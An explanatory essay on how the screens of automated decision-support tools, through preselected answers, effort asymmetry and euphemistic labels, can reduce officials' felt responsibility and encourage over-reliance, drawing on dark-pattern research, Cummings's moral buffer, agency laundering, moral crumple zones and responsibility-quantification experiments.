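# Interface design that makes automated decisions feel less serious and encourages over-reliance

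## Dark patterns, over-reliance and felt responsibility defined

Decision-support software scores an application, ranks a list of households or drafts a letter, and then an official, an aid worker or a soldier looks at the result on a screen and decides what to do. This arrangement is usually called human oversight, meaning that a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it. How well it works depends partly on what the screen shows that person and on how much work each possible response takes. Two bodies of research are relevant. One covers manipulative design and grew up around online shops and cookie banners. The other covers how people use automation and began largely with aircraft cockpits. Neither was developed for settings such as benefits offices, so their terms need some adapting.

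### A caseworker's screen

In a hypothetical example, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim with a "high risk" label at the top. Below the label are two options, "Stop payment" and "Continue payment". "Stop payment" is already selected, and one click confirms it without requiring a reason. If the caseworker picks "Continue payment", a text box opens, and the claim will not close until the caseworker types a reason.

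The caseworker is the decision-maker, the person who uses the tool and formally makes the decision. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision affects, and never sees the screen. A vendor built the software. The agency that employs the caseworker bought it and agreed on its settings with the vendor. Continuing payment here would be an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

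Such a screen can change how the caseworker experiences the decision. Felt stakes are how serious the consequences for the claimant seem to the caseworker when deciding. Felt responsibility is how far the caseworker regards the stopped payment as their own doing. Either can be strong while the other is weak. A caseworker may know that a family will miss its rent and still think "the system stopped it", while another may accept full responsibility for what looks on the screen like a bookkeeping adjustment. Legal accountability is about who must answer for the decision before a court, an ombudsman or a disciplinary board, regardless of what anyone feels. In both examples, the law may hold the agency answerable, or the official whose name is on the letter. The engineer Mary Cummings coined the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface puts between people and the harm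 they cause.

### What counts as a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to" (quoted in Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021, *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*). One of his types is the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel.

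In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) collected 118 examples of dark patterns, mostly from social media and designers' blogs, and sorted them into five strategies. Nagging repeatedly interrupts users with the same request. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, to discourage people from doing it. Sneaking hides or delays information that matters to the user. Interface interference makes some actions more prominent than others, and forced action makes people do one thing before they can do another. The preselected "Stop payment" is a clear example of interface interference. Gray and colleagues add that users are more likely to accept a default if they believe that the product is meant to serve their interests. A caseworker has more reason to believe that about the agency's own software than a shopper has to believe it about an online shop.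 The text box looks like obstruction if somebody added it to discourage overrides.

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, on roughly 11% of the sites. They define dark patterns as designs that benefit an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if fully informed and able to choose alternatives. They describe each pattern by whether it puts unequal burdens on the options, hides its influence, creates false beliefs, withholds information or restricts the choices. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar reproduce a cookie banner from the news site HuffPost that burdens the options unequally. A visitor can accept tracking with one click on "OK" but has to work through seven screens to refuse. The caseworker's text box also puts an unequal burden on the options.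 Designers call this effort asymmetry when rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it.

Neither the banner nor the caseworker's screen needs to contain anything false, so definitions based on trickery fit them awkwardly. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar compared 19 definitions, found no feature common to all of them, and concluded that the label "dark pattern" covers a family of related concerns. Eight of the definitions involve the designer's intent, four involve a benefit to the service and four involve harm to users. For decisions about other people, a fairly broad definition is the most useful: a dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards a choice that serves someone else's interest and that they might not otherwise make.

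### When the user decides about somebody else

In an online shop, a misleading design harms the same person it misleads. The research takes this for granted and rarely discusses it. It is true even of a workplace example collected by Gray and colleagues, in which the app of the ride-hailing company Uber prompts drivers who try to stop for the day to continue towards an arbitrary earnings target. Drivers who keep working lose their own evening. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), which applies the five strategies to car dashboards, still defines dark patterns by whether the choice suits the user.

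At the benefits office, the screen steers the caseworker, but the claimant loses the money. The agency gains by saving on payments, or the vendor gains because it can report that officials nearly always agree with its product. A shopper who has fallen for a hidden subscription will eventually see the charge on a bank statement, but the caseworker may never hear what happened to the claimant and so may never learn from the mistake. The claimant feels the loss but has never seen the screen, so they cannot object to its design.

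The separation also complicates the usual test of harm. Many definitions require a dark pattern to damage the user's own welfare, but the preselected answer may benefit the caseworker by shortening the queue. Those definitions would therefore exclude a screen that helps tired officials stop payments quickly. The philosophical work on manipulation that Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar bring in fits this case better, because it locates the wrong in denying people authorship over their decisions. On that account, the screen can wrong the caseworker by taking over a judgment that was theirs to make, while the claimant can be wronged by losing their income. An agency could remedy one wrong without the other, for example by compensating claimants but leaving the screen unchanged.

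*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024), the most developed attempt to analyse harm from AI interfaces, has the same gap. Of the 27 articles it reviews, only two concern decision-support systems, while twelve concern recommendation systems. The review finds four themes: familiar dark patterns, humanlike cues, explanations that create unearned trust, and designs so smooth that people act without thinking. The paper then builds on the review to propose a model called DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI), which borrows from the engineering of thermostats and other self-regulating devices. In this model, the AI is the controller, the user is the process being controlled, and the interface between them presents the AI's output and collects the user's response.

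An analyst who uses DECAI works through five stages, and the caseworker's screen can serve as the specimen.

1. Describe the user's condition: here, an official who knows benefit rules well, knows little about the scoring model and has a long queue.
2. List the design features and grade how strongly each one pushes, on a scale that runs from "demand" through "encourage", "allow" and "discourage" to "refuse". The preselected answer encourages stopping. The text box discourages continuing.
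3. Work out the effect on the user's behaviour and welfare.
4. Ask how the effect changes as the cycle repeats. The model's update rule is O(t+1) = f(O(t), α·I(t)): the next output depends on the last output O and on the user's recorded response I, with α as the weight given to that response. If the vendor retrains its software on caseworkers' decisions, every unthinking click on "Stop payment" goes in as a confirmation that the flag was right.
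5. Establish how often these updates happen.

The fourth stage is the most useful for a benefits office because it reveals harm that can't be seen in a single decision. But Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia limit the model to one person and one AI system, with the goal of reducing harm to the user, and their diagram leaves out the claimant. Anyone who applies DECAI to officials has to add the decision subject, who bears the result but sends no feedback through the interface.

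### Dark patterns and design pitfalls

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, distinguish dark patterns from harmful effects that arise even though nobody meant to deceive. Their example is an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots behaved identically but explained their actions differently. One showed only numerical estimates of how good each available move was, without giving reasons. The researchers had included it in good faith as a baseline for comparison. Participants with a background in AI nevertheless found it more intelligent because they associated mathematics with intelligence, while those without that background found it intelligent because they could not understand it. Participants only watched the robots, so the experiment is evidence about impressions, not decisions. Still,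 a risk score of "0.87" on a caseworker's screen would invite the same reaction.

Ehsan and Riedl apply their term only to explanations. The wider term "design pitfall" covers any interface choice that unintentionally misleads users. They count perverse incentives as a form of intent, for instance where a company puts adoption of its product ahead of responsible use. They also point out that someone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by using it deliberately. An unchanged screen therefore seems able to become a dark pattern, for example if a vendor adds the preselected answer to save time, learns that it makes benefits officials stop payments wrongly, and keeps it because the agreement figures look good.

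An outsider usually can't tell from the screen what the designer intended. A programmer may have preselected the most likely answer to save clicks, and a lawyer may have wanted the text box as a record of every departure from procedure. Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää (2026), in *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, found that writers on the subject often assert intent, or its absence, without evidence. The causes they list themselves include malice, compromise, pressure from clients or managers, lack of skill, ignorance of psychology, accident and a sincere wish to help. They also object that "the designer" may mean an individual, a team or a whole company. Intent is even harder to establish with government software, because the vendor and the agency can each say that the other chose the settings.

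There is good evidence of intent in online retail. Mathur and colleagues traced dark patterns to 22 outside firms that supply them ready-made, two of which openly advertised features for showing deceptive messages. For the caseworker's screen, comparable evidence would be a contract that rewards the vendor for a high rate of agreement, a trial in which the vendor compared versions of the screen and kept the one with the fewest overrides, or a refusal to change the default after staff complained about it. Such evidence tends to become public only through litigation, audits or leaks.

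Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia disregard intent when they call a design harmful, because intent is hard to discern and the outcome is the same either way. A California privacy rule quoted by Havinen and colleagues also applies whatever the business intended. For the claimant, this approach is surely right. Intent still matters for blame and for the remedy, since a vendor that created a pitfall by accident can be expected to fix it once somebody points it out, while a vendor that profits from the design will have to be compelled. Without documents of the kind just described, it is safest to name the feature, such as "a preselected answer", and use neither label.

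### Over-reliance and how to count it

Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it, whereas over-reliance is a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that users over-rely when they adopt a wrong output or delegate a task they should not delegate. Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for over-reliance. For example, a caseworker who doesn't trust the risk scores may still accept all of them because she has sixty claims to close by five o'clock.

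Applying the first half of the definition to a set of cases requires knowing, for each one, whether the system was right and whether the user followed its recommendation. In an example with invented counts, the system recommends stopping payment on 100 claims, and a later review establishes which of those payments should have been stopped.

| | Caseworkers accept | Caseworkers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
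| System right | 78 (correct reliance) | 2 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| System wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (correct override) | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The bottom row shows how much the caseworkers over-rely on the system. They accept 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 60%. Their overall acceptance rate of 90% does not measure over-reliance. If a better system were right 90 times out of 100, caseworkers who accepted those 90 recommendations and rejected the other ten would have the same acceptance rate without over-relying at all. A low rate does not prove vigilance either. A caseworker who tossed a coin over each of the original claims would accept about half of the recommendations, including about ten of the 20 wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same objection to the "agreement fraction", a measure used in eight of the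 22 experiments they reviewed.

The 12 wrong acceptances may not all reflect over-reliance, because a caseworker might have stopped some of those payments without any software. Raees and Papangelis describe a finer measure, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It requires users to record a judgment before they see the advice. If the caseworkers first judge, correctly, that payment should continue in 15 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, then keep that judgment in 8 cases and abandon it in 7, their "relative self-reliance" is 8 out of 15, or 53%. In the other 5 cases, the caseworker and the system make the same mistake independently. Those claimants also lose their money, but the recommendation doesn't change the result.

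Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 collected such a first judgment. The invented screen shows its recommendation at once, so the agency's log would contain no first judgment to compare. The log also wouldn't show when the system was wrong, unless somebody re-examined a sample of claims or followed the appeals. An agency can therefore know its exact acceptance rate without knowing how much its staff over-rely on the system.

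The table covers only flagged claims, so it misses the errors that occur when the system fails to flag a claim and the caseworker, trusting the absence of a flag, does not check it. It also does not capture the second half of the definition. An official who approves forty stops with one click has handed over a decision that the rules reserve for a person, even if all forty are correct.

### The features to watch

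The text box is a problem because only one answer requires filling it in, not because it adds effort. If the screen required a short reason before either answer, or hid the risk label until the caseworker had noted a provisional view, it would be using cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can see or accept a recommendation. Some screens go further and offer a pseudo-choice, which gives the decision-maker no real power to change the outcome. For example, "Continue payment" might pass the claim to another office, which stops the payment anyway.

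Eight features of decision screens deserve separate attention. Most have counterparts in research on shops and apps, but the last does not, because a shopper is always present at their own purchase.

- Preselected answers: "Stop payment" is already selected when the claim opens.
- Effort asymmetry: stopping takes one click, continuing takes a written reason.
- Removed options: there is no button for asking the claimant to send a missing document.
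- Batch approval: one tick at the top of a list confirms forty stops.
- Hidden reasons: the label reads "high risk", and the data behind it are two menus away or nowhere.
- Mild labels: the button reads "Adjust entitlement" where it could read "Stop payment".
- Humanlike cues: the recommendation comes from an assistant with a first name and a friendly tone.
- Absence of the decision subject: the claimant appears as a reference number, with no household, no history and no words of their own.

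## Theories of how a screen weakens responsibility

A caseworker who stops a payment on a screen sees a reference number instead of the claimant she would face at a counter. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) based her theory of the moral buffer on this kind of distance. She wrote for designers, mainly about weapons and secondarily about hospitals. She argued that the degree of automation, which these designers tended to treat as a technical choice, also affects how far users see the results as their own doing. Other theories attribute the problem to the user's conscience, the organisation that deploys the system, or the way people assign blame after an accident.

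### Cummings's argument

Cummings doesn't number her steps, but the argument has four.

One theory starts with the distance between someone who acts through a computer and the person who bears the result. The two are usually far apart, and emotional distance tends to come with physical distance. The theory's main example is missiles that crews can fire from more than 1,000 miles away. It also draws on the military psychologist Dave Grossman's idea of "mechanical distancing", in which a video screen or a thermal sight makes killing easier because it stands between the person and the target.

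Next, users come to treat the interface as a legitimate authority. Cummings gives the example of APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients but less well for individuals, and its designers recommended it for consultation only. Cummings expects that after a long run of accurate recommendations, overworked staff will begin to use it as a rule of thumb, making its recommendation the default without anyone having decided that it should be.

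In the third step, users attribute agency to the machine. Airline pilots, for instance, ask about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" Drawing on research by Sarter and Woods, Cummings thinks this is most likely with systems that act without human intervention and give little feedback.

Finally, users who see the machine as both an authority and an agent can also hold it responsible for the outcome. Cummings imagines hospital staff telling themselves that the computer, not they, decided to turn off the life support. She compares this to "social loafing", the well-documented tendency of people to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and suggests that the computer may count as another member of the group.

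Small design choices can add to the effect. In one military tool for planning missile strikes, the help feature was a happy cartoon dog. Cummings thought it could detach planners from the deaths they were arranging. In reply to the defence that a friendly screen relieves the stress of the job, she argues that making the work seem fun is the wrong way to relieve it. The same objection would apply to a benefits agency that gave its recommendation software a first name and a smiling face.

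Cummings's other military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training in a highly complex system. They had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution before the system went ahead with it. The solution was therefore an extreme form of preselected answer.

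### Which steps have data behind them

Cummings's main evidence for the effect of distance is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the other person was an accomplice. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the accomplice, but only 35% when he was elsewhere and out of contact. Milgram's own figures differ slightly but still show a large effect of distance. The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to force the man's hand onto a shock plate, and 60% refused when he was only in the same room.

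The cause of the difference is less clear. Moving the victim next door removes the sight of him, most of the sound, and the chance that he will reproach the participant, all at once. An experimenter also stood by giving orders, whereas a caseworker is often alone with the software. Some of Milgram's critics, including Gina Perry, who studied his archive, have argued that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. If those who couldn't see the victim were more suspicious, part of the distance effect reflects doubt about the shocks and has little to do with conscience. Grossman's military evidence has a similar weakness. According to Cummings, Grossman found almost no cases of troops refusing to fire at long range, and many refusals in hand-to-hand combat. But a bomber crew and an infantryman with a bayonet also differ in training, danger and how they receive orders.

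There is good evidence that people follow machines when they shouldn't. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong automated directives even though they could have checked other information that contradicted them. In a second study, published in 2000, the same researchers found that participants made fewer such errors when they had to justify their performance in a simulated flight. This shows that accountability reduces automation bias, which is useful for designing a remedy, but it doesn't establish Cummings's theory that automation reduces the sense of accountability.

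Her most direct evidence that people attribute agency to computers is a set of interviews by Friedman and Millett with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. None of the students had just harmed anyone through an interface, and a person may blame a computer in an interview without feeling any less responsible at work.

The last step has the least support. Cummings quotes other engineers' warnings that users may disclaim responsibility, but she cites no experiment that compared how responsible users felt with two versions of a screen. She often hedges her own claims with "could" and "possibly", and she says that the loss of moral responsibility among people working through computers needs much more research. She did not test whether the dog or APACHE changed how responsible users felt.

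The Patriot case doesn't fill the gap, because it has a simpler explanation. Operators with bad information and ten seconds to act could shoot down a friendly aircraft while feeling entirely responsible for it. The same is true of another case Cummings discusses, the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work this out during combat from readings taken at different times. They believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Cummings acknowledges these usability failures but thinks there is a deeper problem of responsibility. She may be right, but the accidents alone are not enough to show it.

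### The user's conscience

Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer, an object or procedure outside the user's mind, from moral disengagement, which happens within it. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the concept of moral disengagement, theorized that self-censure normally keeps people from cruelty but that they can switch it off. They may use euphemisms, shift responsibility to an authority, spread it over a group, ignore the consequences, or see the victims as less than human. In Cummings's view, disengagement can take place through the buffer.

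Several features of the caseworker's screen match items on Bandura's list. The button label "Adjust entitlement" is a euphemism. Showing a claim without a name or history makes the consequences easier to ignore, and "the system stopped it" shifts responsibility to an authority. In Bandura's account, a person does the rewording herself to quiet her conscience, but the caseworker sees wording that someone else has already chosen.

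His theory therefore fits a caseworker who feels uneasy about a stopped payment and looks for an excuse better than it fits one who closes sixty claims before five o'clock without ever picturing a claimant. The second caseworker has no guilt to get rid of. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask caseworkers what they were thinking at the time, because click logs don't record it.

### The organisation behind the screen

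A benefits agency can gain from the screen whatever its staff feel. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe how an organisation or a person can hide their own part in a decision behind a process. They compare this with money laundering, where a criminal mixes illegal cash with the income of a legitimate business.

Their simplest example involves no computer. A university department chair has the power to abolish an unpopular subject but wants to avoid the anger of those who teach it. The chair appoints a committee whose members all want the subject gone, and when the teachers complain, replies that the committee decided. On the definition that Rubel and colleagues give, someone launders their agency when five things are true:

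1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They give another person, process or entity a causal part in those decisions.
3. They describe that part, openly or by implication, as neutral, relevant or reliable.
4. This obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to give a proper account of events for which they are responsible.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the chair appoints a committee because they sincerely believe the department should be governed democratically, they have to explain only why the committee exists, even if they know how it will probably vote. They can give that explanation honestly. For Rubel and colleagues, being responsible means being open to demands for one's reasons, so laundering is wrong because it makes those demands impossible to press.

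The benefits agency meets the first two conditions by using the software, since it is responsible for payments and has given a scoring model a part in stopping them. It meets the others if it calls the score "objective", doesn't mention that its managers chose the risk threshold to reach a savings target, and answers complaints by pointing to the algorithm. An agency that published the threshold and defended it in public would not be laundering, even if its caseworkers saw the same screen. The interface alone is therefore not enough to diagnose laundering, because the evidence is in what the agency tells claimants, auditors and journalists.

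The definition also allows a human go-between, such as the chair's committee. An agency criticized for its software can say that a trained official made every final decision. But if the agency preselected the answer and allowed the official forty seconds per claim, it is using the official to hide its own part in the decision, much as it might have used the algorithm.

### The operator who takes the blame

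*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Work on a clogged pipe stopped the flow of water in one of the cooling circuits, and the reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps.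 Management had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission criticised the control room's design and the management, but also stated that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

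Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public account left out the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions in which the operators acted. The press coverage, official reports and historical accounts she uses show well enough how the operators came to be blamed. They can't show how common the pattern is, because she picked famous accidents, and her judgement that the operators had little control depends on how she interprets the record.

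### Too little felt, too much blamed

The same features of a screen can make a caseworker feel too little responsibility for a decision and leave her with too much of the blame. Suppose the software flags a claim by mistake, the caseworker clicks once to confirm the preselected "Stop payment", and a family loses its rent money. She barely registers this as her own decision. Six months later the family wins an appeal and the agency opens an inquiry. The log contains her name, the time, and the words "payment stopped by caseworker". It doesn't show that "Stop payment" was already selected when she opened the claim, that the alternative required a written reason, or how many other claims were waiting. The inquiry finds that a qualified official had full authority to continue the payment and did not use it.

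The caseworker's indifference was wrong, because she could have opened the file and didn't. The inquiry is also wrong to treat her formal power to override as practical control. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. A banner reading "You are personally responsible for this decision" might make her feel the weight of each claim, but if the queue and the text box stay the same, it would mostly give the agency something else to cite at the inquiry. Protecting her from discipline without changing the screen would be fairer to her but wouldn't help the next family. A remedy has to change how much the caseworker can influence the result, and checking this requires a way to measure her influence.

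### A formula for the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose such a measure. It covers causal responsibility only, meaning a person's actual contribution to outcomes, and leaves legal and moral responsibility aside. It builds on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A decision that could go either of two ways with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. The general formula is

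Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where H stands for entropy, Z is the action finally carried out, and the Y terms are the information that the automation collected, its analysis of that information, and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for somebody who already knows everything the automation did. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. When a person has the final say and the automation contributes only a recommendation, Y, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X), where X is the person's choice.

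Take 1,000 claims, with a recommendation to stop payment on 500 and to continue it on the other 500. Suppose that overrides are equally common in both groups. Half the payments then end up stopped, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If caseworkers never override, the recommendation settles every case and their share is 0. With 10 overrides, or 1%, it is about 0.08. With 100 overrides, or 10%, anyone who knows the recommendation still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the decision, and the calculation is

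−0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47.

A caseworker who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets a share of 1, while one who contradicts every recommendation gets 0 because her decisions can still be fully predicted from the software's.

The coin toss shows that the measure counts random input as contribution. A hundred overrides that each correct a mistake about a family produce the same 0.47 as a hundred accidental clicks. This is consistent with a definition of causal share, because the coin does determine the outcome, but an agency could not use a high score as proof of careful oversight.

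The result also depends heavily on which claims are counted. If an agency counts only flagged claims, the recommendation is always "stop", so knowing it removes no uncertainty, and the share is 1 if caseworkers override even one flag. Suppose the agency instead counts all 1,000 claims, of which the system flags 50, and caseworkers overturn 5 flags and otherwise follow the system. The share is then about 0.09. Caseworkers rejected 10% of the flags under both methods, so a published figure means little unless the agency also says which claims it counted.

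Douer and Meyer applied the model to a schematic autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times as good it is close to zero. The share rises again when the machine's designers and the operator weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator then has reason to depart from the machine's advice. A low share is therefore not evidence of a bad screen, since a conscientious caseworker with an excellent system and no information of her own would also have a share close to zero. Douer and Meyer conclude that rules that only require a "human in the loop" can mislead, and that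 holding operators responsible for results they barely influenced may expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame.

In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer's model gives the same share of responsibility to an operator who must actively authorise each attack and to one who must actively stop it. The model leaves out the effects of time and assumes an ideal operator who isn't influenced by defaults. Real people respond differently when asked to confirm an action than when asked to veto it, and a preselected answer relies on that difference. The resulting damage can show up in the formula afterwards, as a drop in overrides, but the idealised version can't predict it.

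Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly answer the objection about noise. For a single past event, they add two scores, one for how much the person's own information shaped her assessment and one for how reasonable her action was given what she knew. The reasonableness score compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available one. If continuing a payment is worth 2 units and stopping it 1, stopping scores e¹/e², or about 0.37, and continuing scores 1. An official who decided by tossing a coin would now score lower than a careful one. However, somebody has to put numbers on the harm to claimants, and the score depends on the scale they choose. If the agency uses 20 and 10 for the same two outcomes, stopping scores less than 0.0001.

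### Calculated and felt responsibility in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and said. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers, played factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and defective items tended to be longer. A small square turned red or green to show how the system had classified the item. Participants clicked "Accept" or "Reject" and learned at once whether they were right. Some participants were weak inspectors because their rectangles were hard to tell apart, while the others had easier ones. Everyone used two systems, which classified 69% and 87% of items correctly.

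In a second experiment, 30 students, all given the hard rectangles, used two versions of a strong system. One had the same warning threshold as the strong system in the first experiment. The other was tuned so heavily toward catching defects that it showed red for 80% of items, and about half of those warnings were false alarms.

After using each system, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. The "felt" column below averages their ratings of the three statements that Douer and Meyer used to measure how responsible participants felt.

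| Participants | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The three columns rise and fall together. Across the six rows, the correlation between measured and felt responsibility is 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their own contribution quite accurately. Six averages are limited evidence for that conclusion, since they conceal any differences between individuals.

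The weak inspectors with a strong system did not behave as Cummings's theory would suggest. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but they kept almost half of the decision for themselves. They performed worse than the system alone, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. The inspectors relied too little on the machine, whereas critics of benefits software worry about people relying on it too much. But the participants had no queue and no preselected answer, and they saw the result of every click.

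The "felt" column is also a weaker measure of responsibility than its name suggests. Its three statements are about reliance, covering whether people used the system's indications, relied on them more than on their own abilities, and could have done as well without them. A caseworker could agree that she relied on the risk label and still consider herself responsible for the stopped payment. Only one statement in the questionnaire contained the word "responsible", and it was about people in general, saying that with this system a human remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, weak inspectors with the strong system rated that statement 4.3 and their own contribution 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescale the two sets of answers before comparing them and report a close match. Rescaling removes the difference in level, but that difference may be the more interesting result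 if participants thought that someone can contribute little and remain responsible.

The analysis of what shaped the ratings gives Cummings's argument more support. The ratings depended most on how good participants thought the system was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. If that holds outside the laboratory, a screen that makes a mediocre model look authoritative could make people feel less responsible through its appearance alone. Neither experiment tested this, since all participants saw the same layout and only the accuracy or the warning threshold changed. No one could be harmed in either experiment, where the worst outcome was losing two points for letting a defective part leave an imaginary factory.

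Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on the system's accuracy and on their own share of responsibility, so that operators and their managers can judge that responsibility more accurately. Douer and Meyer also expect that people who correctly sense how little influence they have may lose motivation or interfere more than they should. A caseworker who saw a share of 0.08 on her screen would have a number to support the thought that the system stopped the payment.

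## Experiments on how responsible people feel

To test whether a screen's design makes people feel less responsible, an experiment has to vary the screen, keep the task the same, and measure how responsible participants feel for the result. A recent experiment with a simulated drone varied the screen, but Douer and Meyer didn't. Other researchers vary something similar, such as whether a person acts directly or through a machine, or ask onlookers who is to blame.

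### Ways to measure it

The simplest method is to ask people, usually by having them rate a statement such as "I was responsible for the crash". Their answers are judgements they form afterwards. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish this judgement of agency from the feeling of agency, an immediate and mostly unconscious sense of "I did that".

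Psychologists often measure the feeling of agency using intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. People who act voluntarily tend to perceive the action and its result as closer together in time than they really were. A participant might press a key, hear a tone 400 milliseconds later and estimate the gap at 340. Researchers treat this underestimate as a sign of agency, and an accurate estimate or an overestimate as a sign that the feeling is missing. The psychologist Marc Buehner disputes this reading. He also found binding when a machine pressed the key, and has argued that the effect reflects a belief that one event caused the other.

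Economists tend to give participants a chance to gain by cheating or being unfair, and infer from their choices how responsible they feel. This inference relies on the assumption that feeling responsible deters people from behaving badly, but someone can behave badly and still feel entirely responsible for it.

### Six actions or one

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 people through Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant oversaw an autonomous delivery drone by watching ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

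A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one left to choose from. The AI made no mistakes in the first nine drone flights, so a safe action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 7, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

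Participants with a single action available felt significantly less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. Similarly, only the single-action group made more accurate decisions than the rest. That improvement was almost automatic, because the only button they could press was the right one. More surprisingly, people with two buttons did no better than people with six. Perhaps the AI mostly removed actions that participants would have ruled out anyway.

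Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In this experiment, though, removing some of the options did not measurably improve accuracy, which rose only when people had nothing left to decide.

On the tenth flight, none of the six actions could have saved the drone, so an apparent choice was enough to make participants with several buttons feel responsible for the crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices, and their results suggest that these could make people feel responsible if they don't realize the choice is false. A caseworker with a "Continue payment" button that changes nothing might feel just as responsible as one with real power.

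Earlier crashes are another possible explanation for the drop. Participants with several buttons made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so they had crashed more often by the time they answered. The statement refers to "the crash", but participants who had already crashed several times may not have been thinking only of the last flight. Comparing participants with equal numbers of earlier crashes would help separate the effect of the buttons from that of the mistakes.

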